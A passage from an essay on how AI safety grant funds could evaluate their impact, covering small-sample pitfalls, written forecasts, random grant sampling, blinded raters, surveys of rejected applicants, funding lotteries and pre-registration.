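Finding one doesn't solve the problem. Say the rare grant is worth $2 million, every other grant is worth $10,000, and each costs $40,000. The true average value is $49,800, so the fund is a reasonable use of money. This is what a reviewer of 23 grants would see:

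| Large successes in the sample | Chance | Apparent value per grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | $10,000 |
| One | 29% | About $97,000 |
| Two or more | 8% | At least $183,000 |

The reviewer would conclude that the fund either wastes three-quarters of its money or more than doubles it. No sample of this size can give an answer near the truth. A sample would need 149 grants to have a 95% chance of including at least one large success, and many more to estimate how common large successes are.

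A fund can partly avoid this problem by reviewing large successes separately. They tend to be visible, so a reviewer could quickly search the full list of grants for candidates, examine each one closely, and then take a random sample of the rest. The reviewer would still usually have to rely on judgement to decide what the grant contributed, because a fund with two or three large successes can't find a comparison group for them.

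### Cheaper improvements

Written forecasts would probably provide the most information for the effort. Before deciding, a manager could write down the chance that the applicant will be working full-time in AI safety in eighteen months with the grant, and the chance without it. If that takes ten minutes, 300 applications take 50 hours. Reviewers could later compare the first forecast with what happened to the grantees and the second with what happened to the people the fund rejected. If managers had given rejected applicants a 30% chance on average without a grant, and 55% of them were working full-time in the field anyway, the managers were overestimating how much their grants mattered. The forecasts would have to stay private until the review, since applicants wouldn't want to learn that their funder gave them a one-in-five chance.

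Choosing grants at random would fix the main weakness of Manifund's reviews, which is that the funder picked the cases. With 50 random grants, the margin of error on a hit rate near 50% is about 14 points either way, which is wide but valid. A simple draw would waste effort on Manifund's many tiny grants, so the reviewer could sample larger grants more heavily and adjust for it in the totals. The downside for the funder is mostly embarrassment, as some of the grants drawn will be failures. The draw must also include private grants, so someone with access to the fund's files must do part of the work.

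Raters are likely to be fairer when they don't know who made a grant, or whether there was one. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output*, a study of a small US training course, compared 55 early-career cancer researchers who got places with 47 unsuccessful applicants, using public records of publications and federal grants. The evaluators removed identifying details from the abstracts before coding them for relevance. If an AI safety fund had two experts each spend two hours per piece on 50 pieces of work, it would cost $20,000 at $100 an hour. Finding experts who won't recognise the work would be harder than paying them, because the field is small and most of the work is online.

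Following up rejected applicants costs less than funders might expect. If Alexander surveyed them, as a reader proposed, he would also learn which good projects he had missed. A commenter on the audit proposed paying rejected applicants $50 each to fill in a survey. Paying 304 people, enough for the 152-person comparison, would cost about $15,000, well under half of an average LTFF grant. Searching for each person for ten minutes would take 51 hours and would find some of those who didn't reply. But rejected applicants never agreed to take part in a study, so the fund should ask for permission on the application form.

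A lottery would give a cleaner answer than any of these. If a fund has 40 borderline applications and money for 20, it could choose which 20 to fund at random, and the only systematic difference between the two groups would be the grant. With four such rounds a year, it would have 152 people in each group in about two years. The replication of the science-funding studies also suggests lotteries for borderline applications, partly because losing a draw reveals little about an applicant's ability.

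Commenters on the audit urged MATS to try something like this for one cohort. Ryan Kidd objected that MATS mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that with advanced AI perhaps only a few years away, each cohort is too valuable to select less carefully. The objection about mentors doesn't apply to a fund that only pays stipends. The objection about less careful selection is weak for borderline applicants, since the fund's judgement of them may be little better than chance.

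A fund should publish its definition of success and its planned analysis before anyone looks at the outcomes, whichever comparison it chooses. One commenter pointed out that a programme could otherwise analyse the outcomes privately with an AI model and release the results only if it liked them.
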